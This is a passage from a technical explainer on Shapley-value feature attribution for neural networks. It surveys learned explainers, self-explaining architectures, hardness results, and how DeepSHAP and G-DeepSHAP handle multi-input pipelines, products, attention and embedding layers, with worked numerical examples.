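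An explainer also becomes out of date when its model changes. A company that retrains a fraud detector every night would have to retrain the explainer too, so the computation spent on training it would be spread over only one day's predictions.

*LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) shortens FastSHAP's training by merging the surrogate and explainer into one network. For each coalition, the network adds up the attributions of the features present and uses softmax to turn the sum into a probability, which replaces the surrogate's output. One loss term fits this probability to the original model, and three others keep the attributions consistent with coalition values, single-feature effects and the final prediction.

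LightningSHAP took 25% to 61% less time to train than FastSHAP on eight of ten tabular datasets, but about 50% more on the two smallest. For images, training took 30% less time on CIFAR-10 and 54% less on Imagenette. LightningSHAP was also closer than FastSHAP to the reference Shapley values on all ten tabular datasets. But on the seven with results for unbiased KernelSHAP, LightningSHAP's error was 14 to 47 times as large as KernelSHAP's. Part of this gap may come from the value function, since KernelSHAP averaged over background rows and the learned explainers didn't.

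Napolitano and Cagliero report that LightningSHAP had the lowest total computing time after a few tens of thousands of explanations, but this is hard to confirm from their timings. On census data, LightningSHAP took 911 seconds to train, and the paper lists explanation times of 0.002 seconds for LightningSHAP and 0.043 seconds for DeepSHAP. If those times are for one explanation, LightningSHAP's total time falls below DeepSHAP's after about 22,000 explanations, but if they are for 1,000, as the paper describes them, that takes about 22 million.

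In a simulation of network intrusion detection where the model and the explainers were retrained every day, LightningSHAP reduced the total time by up to 70% compared with FastSHAP. Permutation sampling, which needs no training, was much slower overall, but its errors were 11 to 14 times smaller.

Explainers of this kind also require every input to have the same features. The inputs to *neural operators*, which serve as fast substitutes for physical simulations, can vary. The same operator can take an air flow measured at 128 points or at 1,024, and the points may be in different places each time. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an explainer that outputs a density over space. Adding up the density over a region gives that region's attribution, whatever grid the data came on. The method uses the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley values to infinitely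 many players.

The next table compares four methods on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Each score is the correlation between a method's attributions and reference attributions computed from 300,000 model evaluations. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input being explained.

| Grid points | KernelSHAP | Regression MSR | Integrated Gradients | OperatorSHAP |
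|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.958 | 0.900 |

KernelSHAP's collapse is unsurprising, because it had only 2,048 coalitions for estimating 1,024 unknowns. Integrated Gradients is a stronger competitor to OperatorSHAP. It needs no training and was at least as accurate at every resolution, but it took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation on the problems where it matched OperatorSHAP's faithfulness. Stiller and colleagues say it did well because most of their problems are close to additive.

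OperatorSHAP has a clearer advantage when the output is a yes-or-no decision. The gradient of such an output is zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients assigns zero to every point. On the decision version of Burgers' equation, OperatorSHAP's correlation with the reference was 0.990 at 64 points and 0.831 at 1,024.

Training saved more model evaluations than it used only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaced. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many explanations of an unchanged model.

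### Predicting from the attributions

ViaSHAP removes the separate explainer. The network outputs one attribution per feature for each class and adds these up to make its prediction, applying a final function such as softmax if necessary. The attributions therefore always sum to the network's output before that function, but this alone doesn't make them Shapley values.

Alkhatib and colleagues therefore train ViaSHAP to minimize the ordinary prediction error plus FastSHAP's regression loss multiplied by a constant β. The coalition values come from running the same network on the input with some features set to a baseline. Because ViaSHAP's prediction is the sum of its attributions, it can move credit from one feature to another without changing the prediction. At the lowest total loss, the attributions must therefore be the ones that best fit the coalition values, which are the Shapley values.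 Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the best possible network computes them exactly.

The second loss also affects what the network predicts. Suppose it has learned the sickness score perfectly and assigns the exact values of 1 and 1 to a patient with both symptoms. The score for fever alone is 5, but fever's attribution is only 1, so the squared error for this coalition is 16, as it is for cough alone. Since the attributions are already the best available, the network can reduce this loss only by making the symptoms interact less in its predictions. A very large β should therefore push ViaSHAP towards a sum of separate effects, even when the true relationship is more complicated.

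The experiments are consistent with this reasoning, though the predictions lost little accuracy at ordinary settings. Raising β made the attributions more accurate and left the predictions about as good, until β reached roughly 200 times its usual value and the network no longer learned properly.

Across 25 tabular datasets, ViaSHAP's predictive accuracy depended mainly on the type of network. The best version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It had the best average rank of the seven models compared, though its lead over two tree methods, XGBoost and random forests, was not statistically significant. Versions built from ordinary layers ranked below all their competitors, even with as many parameters.

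The Shapley loss may not be the cause of that, since an otherwise identical Kolmogorov–Arnold network predicted significantly worse without it. The loss may have reduced overfitting by discouraging interactions. All the models also used default settings, and neural networks usually need more tuning than tree methods on tabular data.

ViaSHAP's attributions were closer than FastSHAP's to the converged KernelSHAP values. However, the models being explained were ViaSHAP networks, which had been trained to agree with their own attributions. The result is a good reason to consider ViaSHAP for a new model, but ViaSHAP can't explain an existing network.

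### Limiting each component to a few features

Wang, Wang and Inouye proposed a stricter design, *ShapNets*, in 2021. These networks consist of small modules that each take only a few inputs, so a program can evaluate every coalition within a module. A module with four inputs has 16 coalitions, so covering the 784 pixels of a digit image with 196 such modules takes 3,136 small evaluations.

In a *shallow* ShapNet, the prediction is the sum of the modules' outputs, so each feature's exact Shapley value is the sum of its values from all the modules, as with the leaves in TreeSHAP. But the network can represent an interaction only if some module contains all the features involved. Covering every pair of pixels in a digit image would take 306,936 modules, and a handwritten loop involves many more than two pixels.

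A *deep* ShapNet can combine distant features by passing each module's Shapley values on as inputs to the next layer. Each module's calculation is still exact, but the final attributions are generally approximate. By the second layer, the value that represents one feature already depends on others, so switching it off isn't the same as removing the feature from the input. In the three-feature product, a deep ShapNet that first combines two of the features gives the same wrong shares as DeepSHAP's chaining. Wang and colleagues prove only that deep ShapNets preserve the sum and give nothing to missing features.

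*HarsanyiNet*, which Lu Chen, Siyu Lou and three co-authors introduced in 2023, is a deeper network that still gives exact values. Its hidden units represent joint effects of features, each of which disappears if any of its features is absent. HarsanyiNet divides each effect equally among its features, as PolySHAP does with the terms of its polynomial, but in a single forward pass. It stays fast because there can't be more joint effects than hidden units.

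### Why exact values are hard to compute

These designs avoid a difficulty that applies to networks in general. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many for which nobody has found one. A method is efficient if its running time grows as a power of the problem's size n, such as n³, instead of exponentially.

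A short argument shows why a network's Shapley values can be this hard. Take a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". A network can have one hidden unit per condition and an output that is 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose we fill in absent features by independent coin flips. The average output is then the share of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that solve the puzzle. Because the Shapley values add up to the output minus this average, we get

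$$\text{number of solutions}=2^n\Big(f(x)-\sum_i\phi_i\Big).$$

An efficient method for exact Shapley values would therefore also let us count the solutions of any such puzzle. Even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

With a background set of 100 rows, the average is easy to compute, so this argument fails. The problem is still hard because the value function is complicated for coalitions between the empty and the full one. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that the problem is hard for a simple class of networks, and note that earlier work found it intractable even for one sigmoid unit with binary inputs. The sigmoid causes the difficulty by making every feature's effect depend on the others.

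The difficulty of computing SHAP values can depend more on the value function and data distribution than on the model. In 2021, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues proved that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. They also considered a classifier that returns one of its features unchanged. Its marginal SHAP values are trivial to compute, but its conditional values are intractable under a *naive Bayes* distribution, in which the features are related only through one common cause.

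### Narrow networks with binary weights

Marzouk and colleagues looked for the properties that make a network hard to explain. They studied *binarised* networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1, using the marginal value function. Each unit in such a network counts the inputs that equal their weights and outputs +1 if there are at least R of them, where the threshold R may differ between units.

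A single unit that counts is easy to explain against a single baseline. Each feature raises the count when we add it, lowers it, or makes no difference, so the output depends only on how many of each of the first two kinds are present. With 784 inputs, at most 393 × 393 = 154,449 combinations of these two numbers matter, instead of 2⁷⁸⁴ coalitions. This shortcut doesn't work for an ordinary sigmoid unit, because its weights can all differ and almost every coalition can have a different total.

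If a layer has several units, the computation must keep a separate count for each. Marzouk and colleagues convert the network into a *tensor train*, a chain of small tables with one table per feature, for which they can compute exact SHAP values efficiently. If W is the network's *width*, the largest number of units in a layer, and R is the largest threshold, the conversion takes time proportional to Rᵂ multiplied by a power of the network's other dimensions. The base is R rather than the number of inputs because a count can stop once it reaches the threshold.

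This running time is polynomial for any fixed width, but the power grows with the width, which weakens the result. With thresholds as high as 784, Rᵂ is about 480 million for a width of 3 and about 10²⁹ for a width of 10. Marzouk and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by also keeping the thresholds small, which they describe as sparsity. With a threshold of 5 and a width of 10, Rᵂ is less than 10 million. The network can then have many layers and inputs without an exponential increase in time.

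Making the network shallow doesn't help. A binarised network can represent the logic puzzle with only one hidden layer. That layer has one unit per condition, so it gets wider as conditions are added, which is consistent with width being the obstacle.

Few networks used in practice are narrow enough to benefit. The ViaSHAP networks for tabular data had layers of 64 and 128 units, and even with a threshold of 2, a width of 64 makes Rᵂ about 18 quintillion. The result also doesn't extend to ordinary networks, because computing exact SHAP values is intractable even for a single sigmoid unit, which has a width of one.

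### Good approximations despite the hardness

If computing exact SHAP values is NP-hard for a class of networks, no efficient method can compute them for every network in that class unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The exact values may still be easy to compute for some networks in the class, and approximate values may be easy to compute for all of them.

Sampling random orderings of the features illustrates this. If the output is a probability, adding a feature can never change it by more than 1 in either direction. A standard bound on averages of such numbers, Hoeffding's inequality, then tells us that all n attributions are within ε of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of orderings is at least

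$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For the 784 pixels of a digit image, keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 8,300 orderings. Each ordering requires 785 model evaluations against a single baseline, for a total of about 6.5 million. This is slow but possible, and doubling the number of pixels would only slightly more than double the total. The bound holds for every network, including those that encode logic puzzles.

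However, an error of 0.05 may be too large to be useful. If 784 pixels share a change of 1 in the output, the average attribution is about 0.001. Estimating each one to within, for example, 10% of its own size is much more demanding, and Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing such a relative error is also NP-hard. In 2023, Arenas and colleagues proved further limits on approximation for certain simple classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. These hardness results don't rule out good approximations, but they limit what anyone can guarantee about small attributions in every network.

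A fast learned explainer is compatible with all of this. FastSHAP takes milliseconds because it was trained for hours on coalitions of one particular model, and its output is still an estimate. The theorem about its best possible explainer doesn't bound the training time needed to find that explainer or the size it would have to be. For a network that encodes a hard puzzle, either could grow exponentially. The same applies to ViaSHAP, whose attributions are exact only at an optimum that ordinary training may never reach.

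## Networks with several inputs

DeepSHAP can explain a network with several inputs, regardless of how the layers got their weights. It is often said to require a single input and end-to-end training, in which one training run adjusts all the layers together, but it requires neither. Its limits come from the operations that join the inputs and from any break in the path that carries multipliers from the output back to each input.

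### Several inputs as one long vector

A medical network might take a 784-pixel scan and 20 blood measurements as inputs. Joining the two inputs into a single list of 804 numbers makes the network an ordinary function of 804 features, so the Shapley formula and DeepSHAP's chain rule apply unchanged. The backward pass ends at both inputs, giving 784 multipliers for the scan and 20 for the blood measurements.

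According to SHAP's documentation, DeepExplainer accepts a list of tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks compute with. For a network with several inputs, it returns a list of attribution arrays, one per input. For such a network, the older TensorFlow code stops with an error if the user passes anything but a list of the correct length.

That code checks additivity over all the inputs together, so it can't detect when credit has moved from the scan to the blood measurements.

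The claim may come from practical problems with the library. SHAP's official *Multi-input Gradient Explainer MNIST Example* explains a network with two inputs, but it uses GradientExplainer instead of DeepExplainer, so a reader could conclude that DeepExplainer can't handle such networks. Another possible source is SHAP's *WIP*, an unfinished fix for recurrent layers in TensorFlow 2. Its developer could explain these layers when each layer fed only the next, but was struggling with networks that concatenate several inputs. Testers then found that all the attributions were zero, because TensorFlow did not expose the individual operations to the library.

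TensorFlow 2 records an ordinary plus sign as an operation called AddV2, but the older code has a rule for Add and not for AddV2. In eager mode, a network that adds two branches together could therefore fail at the addition.

### Sums, products and attention

Concatenation places two vectors end to end without changing any values, so multipliers pass through it unchanged. Addition is also linear. When a network scores the scan and the blood measurements separately and adds the two scores, each input's total attribution is exactly the change in its own score, even if the Rescale rule divides the scan's total badly among its pixels.

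When a network concatenates two inputs, each ReLU unit in the next layer usually combines both. The Rescale rule's error can then shift credit from one input to the other, as well as among the features within each input.

Products need their own rule. Suppose y = a × b, where a comes from one input and b from the other. The baseline is (1, 1) and the explicand is (3, 2), so y rises from 1 to 6. Changing only a adds 2, and changing only b adds 1. The remaining increase of 2 occurs only when both change, and the Shapley values split it equally between a and b.

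| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient at the explicand × change in input | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient at the baseline × change in input | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The gradient at the explicand counts the shared part twice and the gradient at the baseline leaves it out, so averaging the two gives the exact values.

SHAP's TensorFlow code has a rule for products. It computes the output with one factor changed at a time and averages over the two orderings:

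$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\big[(a^e b^b-a^b b^b)+(a^e b^e-a^b b^e)\big]=\tfrac12\,(2+4)=3.$$

In PyTorch, a product is easier to miss. Tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains that PyTorch versions of the method usually keep a dictionary of the nonlinear operations whose gradients they replace, and everything else keeps its ordinary gradient. SHAP's PyTorch backend attaches its rules to modules. A product written as `a * b` in the network's code isn't a module, so it would get the ordinary gradient. The attributions would then sum to 3 or 7, depending on whether the code evaluates the gradient at the baseline or at the explicand. The additivity check, if it is on, should catch either error.

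There is a workaround for users who can add a rule for a one-input function but not for a product. They can rewrite the product as

$$ab=\tfrac14\big[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\big],$$

which uses only sums and squares. In the example, a + b rises from 2 to 5, so its square rises by 21, and the Rescale rule gives 14 of that to a and 7 to b. The difference a − b rises from 0 to 1, so its square rises by 1, of which a gets 2 and b gets −1. The attributions are (14 − 2)/4 = 3 and (7 + 1)/4 = 2, the exact values. The same algebra works for any baseline and explicand.

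Attention computes several products in a row. Each position, such as a word or an image patch, has up to three vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The layer takes the dot product of a query with every key, turns the results into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In a network that reads an image and a text, the queries may come from the words and the keys and values from the image patches, in which case much of the information that passes between the two inputs goes through products.

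By June 2026, Captum's DeepLIFT code had rules for each of these steps. For a product of two matrices, it multiplies the change in each matrix by the average of the other matrix's explicand and baseline values. In the example, the multipliers are 1.5 for a and 2 for b, which again give the exact attributions. Like SHAP's TensorFlow code, Captum's code breaks softmax into simpler steps. It also applies its rules to operations that aren't modules, such as `torch.exp(x)`, which module hooks can't intercept.

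Captum's rules assume that the first dimension of every tensor lists the explicands and then the baselines. If a network moves that dimension during a calculation, the rules may compare the wrong halves, so checking the sum of the attributions is worthwhile here too.

SHAP's older TensorFlow code lists matrix multiplication as an operation it can handle when both inputs change, but it uses the formula for elementwise multiplication. That formula divides an array with the shape of the output by one with the shape of the input, and in an attention layer the two shapes usually differ. This version is therefore likely to fail on a network that multiplies two changing matrices.

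Chaining gives only an approximate result for attention, even with a correct rule for every step. The two-player split is exact for a single dot product, because a dot product is a sum of separate products. But attention multiplies the query by the key and then multiplies the result by the value. Without the softmax, this has the same form as the three-feature product in the first section, so chaining gives the value half the credit instead of a third. If the query comes from the text and the key and value come from the image, the text gets too little credit.

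Researchers have proposed other rules for attention in *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a related method that divides up the output itself instead of its change from a baseline. In 2022, Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. If a is an attention weight in our example, b gets the whole output of 6 and a gets nothing. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the output equally between the two factors, so each gets 3. These rules may produce useful explanations of transformers, but their shares add up to 6 instead of 5, so they aren't estimates of the SHAP values for this baseline.

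### Pipelines with parts that have no gradient

DeepSHAP can work on a model whose parts were trained separately. If one team trains an image network and another trains a classifier on its outputs, a user can load both into the same program and connect them. The backward pass then runs through both as if they had always been one network.

The gradient path breaks if one part is an ensemble of decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. It also breaks if one part runs on another company's server, or if the user has only a file of embeddings and not the network that produced them.

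G-DeepSHAP repairs some of these breaks by passing attributions between whole models instead of layers. Chen and colleagues call this the *generalised rescale rule*. Suppose the first model produces several intermediate outputs s, such as a credit score and a fraud score, and the second model uses them to make a prediction. For one baseline, G-DeepSHAP computes each original feature j's attribution as

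$$\psi_j=\sum_s \phi_j(s)\,\frac{\phi_s}{\Delta s}.$$

Here φₛ is the attribution to s for the second model's prediction, Δs is the change in s from the baseline, and φⱼ(s) is feature j's contribution to that change. Each model can have its own explanation method, such as TreeSHAP for trees, the Rescale rule for networks and exact values for linear models. G-DeepSHAP repeats the step for longer chains and averages the final attributions over the background set.

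For example, suppose an applicant's credit score is 700 and the baseline's is 600, and this difference raises the bank's estimated chance of repayment by 0.2. If the applicant's payment history accounts for 80 of the 100 points and the age of their accounts for the other 20, payment history gets 0.2 × 80/100 = 0.16 and account age gets 0.04.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the method used for each model gives attributions with the correct sum, the attributions have the correct sum at every stage of the chain. This holds because the contributions to s always add up to Δs, so the rule distributes all the credit that s received. As with DeepSHAP, the attributions are exact if every model in the chain is linear.

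When the second model is a tree, dividing by Δs can cause large errors. Suppose the bank's tree adds 0.2 for any score of 650 or more. The baseline score is 649. The applicant's is 650, because a better payment history added 80 points and newer accounts took away 79. The score gets the full 0.2 for a change of one point. Payment history therefore gets 0.2 × 80 = 16 and account age gets −15.8, even though the prediction can't exceed 1.

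The exact Shapley values are 0.2 and 0. The better payment history takes the score past 650 whether or not we include the newer accounts, and the newer accounts never change the outcome. The G-DeepSHAP attributions still sum to 0.2. Averaging over 100 baselines would reduce the error but not remove it, since one such baseline would still add 0.16 to the average for payment history. A ReLU can't cause this problem because its Rescale multiplier is never more than 1. For a pipeline that ends in trees, it makes sense to check the attributions for each baseline as well as their average.

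### Tests on mixed pipelines

The digit test from the section on DeepSHAP used a pipeline of this kind, a convolutional network followed by boosted trees. The pipeline classified 99.8% of test images correctly. G-DeepSHAP found influential pixels quickly. It also assigned credit to the empty centre of the zero, which makes sense because a filled centre would suggest another digit.

The second pipeline simulated a bank that buys scores from other companies. Chen and colleagues divided the 22 features of HELOC, a public dataset on home-equity credit, among three models. A set of boosted trees produced a fraud score, a neural network produced a credit score, and a second set of boosted trees combined both scores with the bank's own features to predict whether the customer was a good risk. The researchers explained 1,000 predictions against 100 baselines and then replaced the five features with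 the largest positive or negative attributions.

By this test, G-DeepSHAP chose features about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, and it was several orders of magnitude faster than either. It was also much more accurate than LIME and about ten times as fast. However, the bank's model was not very good, since it ranked a randomly chosen good customer above a bad one only 68% of the time (a score of 0.681), where guessing would achieve 50%. The simulation shows that the method can work on such a pipeline, but a test on one that a bank relies on would be more informative.

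Explaining only the bank's model shows mainly that the fraud and credit scores matter, which doesn't help a rejected applicant much. G-DeepSHAP traces the attributions back to the inputs behind those scores. The fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the customer had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on how recently they had missed payments.

The three companies could compute these attributions without sharing their models. The bank would explain its own prediction and send each score's attribution to the company that produced the score. That company would divide the attribution among its own features and send the results back. KernelSHAP can't do this because it has to run the whole pipeline on every hybrid input. Chen and colleagues say they know of no other method that can.

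The companies would still have to cooperate closely. They need consistent baselines, so each must hold data on the same reference customers. The rule also works on one baseline at a time, so in a setup like this one the bank would have to send 100 numbers per score for each applicant.

In a third test, the last step of the pipeline was the *loss*, a formula that measures how wrong a prediction is. Attributions for the loss show which features led to the model's errors. Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict death from health surveys up to 2008 and tested them on surveys from 2009 to 2014. They deliberately switched weight from kilograms to pounds in the last four of those years. The error was visible among people who had died, because weight's attributions for the loss were clearly too high. It was hard to see among survivors, because the model associated high weight with lower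 risk, so the error made its already correct predictions more confident.

G-DeepSHAP was about a hundred times as fast as KernelSHAP, IME and LIME on this task. It was the best of the four at finding the features that lowered the loss, and close to the best at finding those that raised it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that G-DeepSHAP shares DeepSHAP's bias and its dependence on how a model is built. They also found that attributions became consistent when they used 1,000 baselines, ten times as many as they used for the bank. They recommend exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, but acknowledge that this advice is hard to follow in credit scoring because no company has access to the whole pipeline. G-DeepSHAP may then be the best explanation available, despite these limitations.

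### Replacing inputs together or separately

With several inputs, the value function has to settle one more question: whether the absent inputs should all come from the same background row.

Suppose a network checks whether a caption matches a picture. We can reduce this to y = a × b, where a describes the picture, b describes the caption, and both are either −1 or 1. The output is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Every pair in the data matches: half are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1). We want to explain the output for (1, 1).

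| Source of absent inputs | Output with neither input | With one input | With both | Attribution of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same background row | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate background rows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the baseline picture and caption come from the same row, they match, so the network gives them the same score as the explicand. The difference to explain is then zero, and both inputs get zero attribution. If they come from separate rows, the baseline is a random picture with a random caption, and each input gets half the credit for the match. Both results are exact Shapley values, but someone who wants to know why the network accepted a caption probably needs the second, because the first suggests that neither input matters.

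SHAP's TensorFlow code takes the same row from each input's background array. To compare the example being explained with random pairs instead, a user can shuffle the rows of one background array before passing it to DeepExplainer. The library then computes its average output from the shuffled pairs too, so the attributions should still have the right sum.

Whichever baseline we choose, the coalitions between the empty and the full one will combine inputs that don't belong together. One patient's scan may be paired with another patient's notes, and the training data probably never paired a scan of a healthy lung with a report of a tumour. Nothing in training determines what the network should output for such a pair, yet the Shapley values depend on that output. SHAP's own example with two inputs is an extreme case. It feeds the same digit to both inputs, so a coalition with only one input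 present can give the network a 3 and a 7 at once, which never happened in training.

DeepSHAP still has this problem, even though it runs the network only on complete records (the explicand and the baselines). The Shapley values it approximates are defined using mixed records, and its rule for products combines values from the explicand and a baseline inside the network.

Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing baselines similar to the explicand could reduce the number of implausible combinations. An older man's scan is more plausible with another older man's blood measurements than with a child's. The older TensorFlow code makes this fairly easy because it also accepts a function that returns a background set for a given explicand. However, that version's additivity check needs a fixed average prediction, so the user has to switch the check off and compare the sums separately.

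### Masking mixed inputs for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP only needs the model's outputs, so it can handle products, attention and trees. For y = a × b, it would evaluate the four coalitions and get attributions of 3 and 2. But someone has to write the code that turns a coalition into a valid set of inputs.

Suppose the network takes a scan, a table of blood measurements and a doctor's note. Most implementations expect one row of zeros and ones for each coalition, so a wrapper function has to split that row into three parts and fill in the absent features in each input. It can replace absent patches of the scan with patches from a background patient's scan, and absent blood measurements with that same patient's values.

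Text is harder because notes differ in length, and words in the same position in two notes do not correspond. The wrapper therefore usually deletes the absent words or replaces them with a special mask token, which gives the inputs different kinds of baseline. The attributions for the blood measurements are relative to other patients' measurements, while those for the note are relative to a blank note. If the note gets more credit than the blood measurements, part of the reason may be that blanking the note is a more drastic change than substituting another patient's measurements.

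Another approach is to *serialise* the record, which means writing all of it as text, so that a language model can read "Age: 74. Haemoglobin: 11.2." together with the note. The same masking code then works for everything, but the features should still be whole fields. A language model may divide 11.2 into several tokens, and a coalition that kept only the first would give the model a haemoglobin value that was not in the record, such as 11 or a broken number.

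How finely we divide each input also matters, because grouping features can change the credit given to the others. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if every part of the scan and one blood measurement are present. If the scan is a single feature, the scan and the measurement get 1/2 each. If we cut the scan into 16 patches, 17 features share the credit equally, so the measurement gets 1/17 and the patches get 16/17 in total. If we added up the attributions in each input and reported that the prediction was "94% scan", that figure would reflect the size of the patches more than the network.

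*Owen values*, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups, avoid this. They first divide the credit among the inputs, then each input's share among its features. In the example, the measurement keeps its 1/2 and each patch gets 1/32. Owen values also require fewer coalitions, because when we divide one input's share, each of the other inputs is either entirely present or entirely absent. For three inputs with 16 features each, an exact calculation needs at most about 786,000 coalitions instead of 281 trillion.

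### One feature per input

If we only want to know how much each input contributed, we can treat the scan, the table and the note as one feature each. Three features have only eight coalitions, so we can evaluate all of them and avoid sampling error. With 100 background rows, this takes at most 800 model evaluations, compared with 5 million for the digit image.

Suppose the network predicts a patient's risk of disease, and the average outputs for the eight coalitions are as follows.

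| Inputs present | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Scan | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blood | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Scan and blood | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The note never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. The scan adds 0.20 without the blood measurements and 0.40 with them, so its value is the average, 0.30. The blood measurements add 0.10 without the scan and 0.30 with it, so their value is 0.20. The three values sum to 0.50, the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk.

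A doctor can't learn from these values which part of the scan looked suspicious. The zero for the note is also ambiguous, because a worrying phrase and a reassuring one could cancel out, like opposing pixels in a block. A reasonable approach is to start with the eight coalitions, then examine the parts of any input that matters or whose value is surprisingly zero.

Adding up each array that DeepSHAP returns gives one number per input. As with the gene pathways, these sums generally differ from the values for whole inputs, unless the network simply adds a separate score for each input. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend sums of this kind for groups of features that don't overlap.

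The eight coalitions also show how much the network combines its inputs. The scan alone raises the risk by 0.20 and the blood measurements alone raise it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The extra 0.20 is their interaction, which the Shapley values split equally between the two inputs.

InterSHAP, which Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns this into a score. It uses the Shapley interaction index to separate each input's own effect from the inputs' joint effects, and reports the joint effects as a share of the total. In the example, the separate effects are 0.20 and 0.10 and the joint effect is 0.20, so the share is 0.20/0.50, or 40%. A low share would suggest that the network treats its inputs almost independently, so a simpler model that adds a separate score for each input might do as well.

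An interaction score can show effects that don't appear in the attributions. In the caption example with matching background rows, both inputs had an attribution of zero. Changing either input alone lowers the output by 1, but changing both leaves it unchanged, so the interaction is 2. Each input's attribution is its separate effect of −1 plus half the interaction, which is 1, so the two cancel. The same calculation as before gives a joint share of 50%.

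With separate background rows, neither input has an effect on its own, and the joint share rises to 100%. Comparisons of two networks by such a score should therefore use the same background rows, paired in the same way.

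## Dense embeddings as features

Multi-input networks often combine their inputs as embeddings. For example, a scan and a doctor's note each become a vector of several hundred numbers, and the later layers use only these vectors. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP can assign an attribution to each number, but knowing that coordinate 317 raised the predicted risk by 0.02 doesn't help a doctor understand the prediction.

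The alternative depends on where the embedding occurs. An embedding layer inside the network may produce it from a token or a category. A separate encoder may produce it, so the predictive model receives only the finished vector. Or the embedding may itself be the output to be explained, as in a search engine that ranks pictures by how close their vectors are to the query's vector.

### Lookup layers

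An embedding layer is a table with one row per token. If "good" is token 2,204 in the vocabulary, the layer returns row 2,204, and later layers never receive the number itself. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 2,205 might be "harbour". There is no row 2,204.5, so it makes no sense to ask how the prediction changes when the token number rises slightly. The same is true of user numbers, postcodes and other category codes.

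In PyTorch this shows up as a software error, because gradients require floating-point numbers but embedding layers accept only integers. *Integrated Gradients for RNNs*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, describes this conflict. Converting the numbers back to integers just before the lookup removes the error message but stops gradients from reaching the input, as a code example in *Integrated gradients with captum and handmade transformer model* shows. The usual solution is to compute attributions at the embedding layer's output. In *Using captum with nn.Embedding getting RuntimeError*, a user fixed the problem by switching from Captum's Integrated Gradients to the version for layers.

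The ordinary rules apply again at the layer's output, because the vectors are continuous. Let e be the vector of the explicand's token, b the vector of the baseline's token in the same position, and mₖ the multiplier that reaches coordinate k. The token's attribution is then

$$\phi_{\text{token}}=\sum_k m_k\,(e_k-b_k).$$

Suppose "good" has the vector (0.8, 0.1), the baseline token "the" has (0.2, 0.3), and the multipliers are 1 and −0.5. The coordinates contribute 0.6 and 0.1, so "good" gets an attribution of 0.7.

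SHAP's older TensorFlow code does this sum automatically and returns one attribution per token number. Its rule for lookups adds the coordinates' contributions and divides the total by the difference between the two token numbers. If "the" is number 4, the multiplier is 0.7/2,200. The final step multiplies by the same difference, so the arbitrary numbers cancel and the token gets 0.7. If both tokens are the same, the attribution is zero.

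TensorFlow doesn't normally pass gradients to integers, so in eager mode the code temporarily labels the token numbers as floating-point while TensorFlow records the lookup. The code does this only for 32-bit integers. The lookup operation also accepts 64-bit integers, according to TensorFlow's reference page *tf.raw_ops.ResourceGather*, so a network that uses them may fail.

The PyTorch version requires more work from the user. According to SHAP's documentation, DeepExplainer can take a model and one of its layers and compute attributions for that layer's input. The right choice is therefore the layer after the embedding layer, since the embedding layer's own input is the token IDs. But if the embedding also reaches the output by another route, such as a connection that skips the chosen layer, the attributions omit that route's contribution. SHAP's release notes from October 2023 to May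 2026 mention no new support for PyTorch embedding layers.

It is safer to split the network by running the lookup first, then giving DeepExplainer the rest of the network with the vectors as its input. That second part must still define its ReLU and pooling steps as modules. gabrieltseng (2018) acknowledged this limitation in *PyTorch Deep Explainer*, the pull request that added PyTorch support. Captum offers a similar split by temporarily replacing the embedding layer, so the user doesn't have to rewrite the model.

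KernelSHAP avoids these problems because it can replace one token ID with another before the embedding lookup. A film recommender that takes a user ID and a film ID has two features and therefore four coalitions. With 100 background rows, computing exact SHAP values takes at most 400 model evaluations, however long the embedding vectors are.

### Summing coordinates or switching the whole vector

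The attribution of 0.7 for "good" is the sum of the attributions of its embedding coordinates. As with grouped pixels, this sum generally differs from the attribution the token would get if it were treated as a single feature.

Suppose the three-feature product from earlier sections is f = e₁ × e₂ × z, where e₁ and e₂ are the two coordinates of an embedding and z is a blood measurement. All three are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the explicand. Each coordinate gets 1/3, for a total of 2/3, but the embedding gets 1/2 if it is treated as a single feature.

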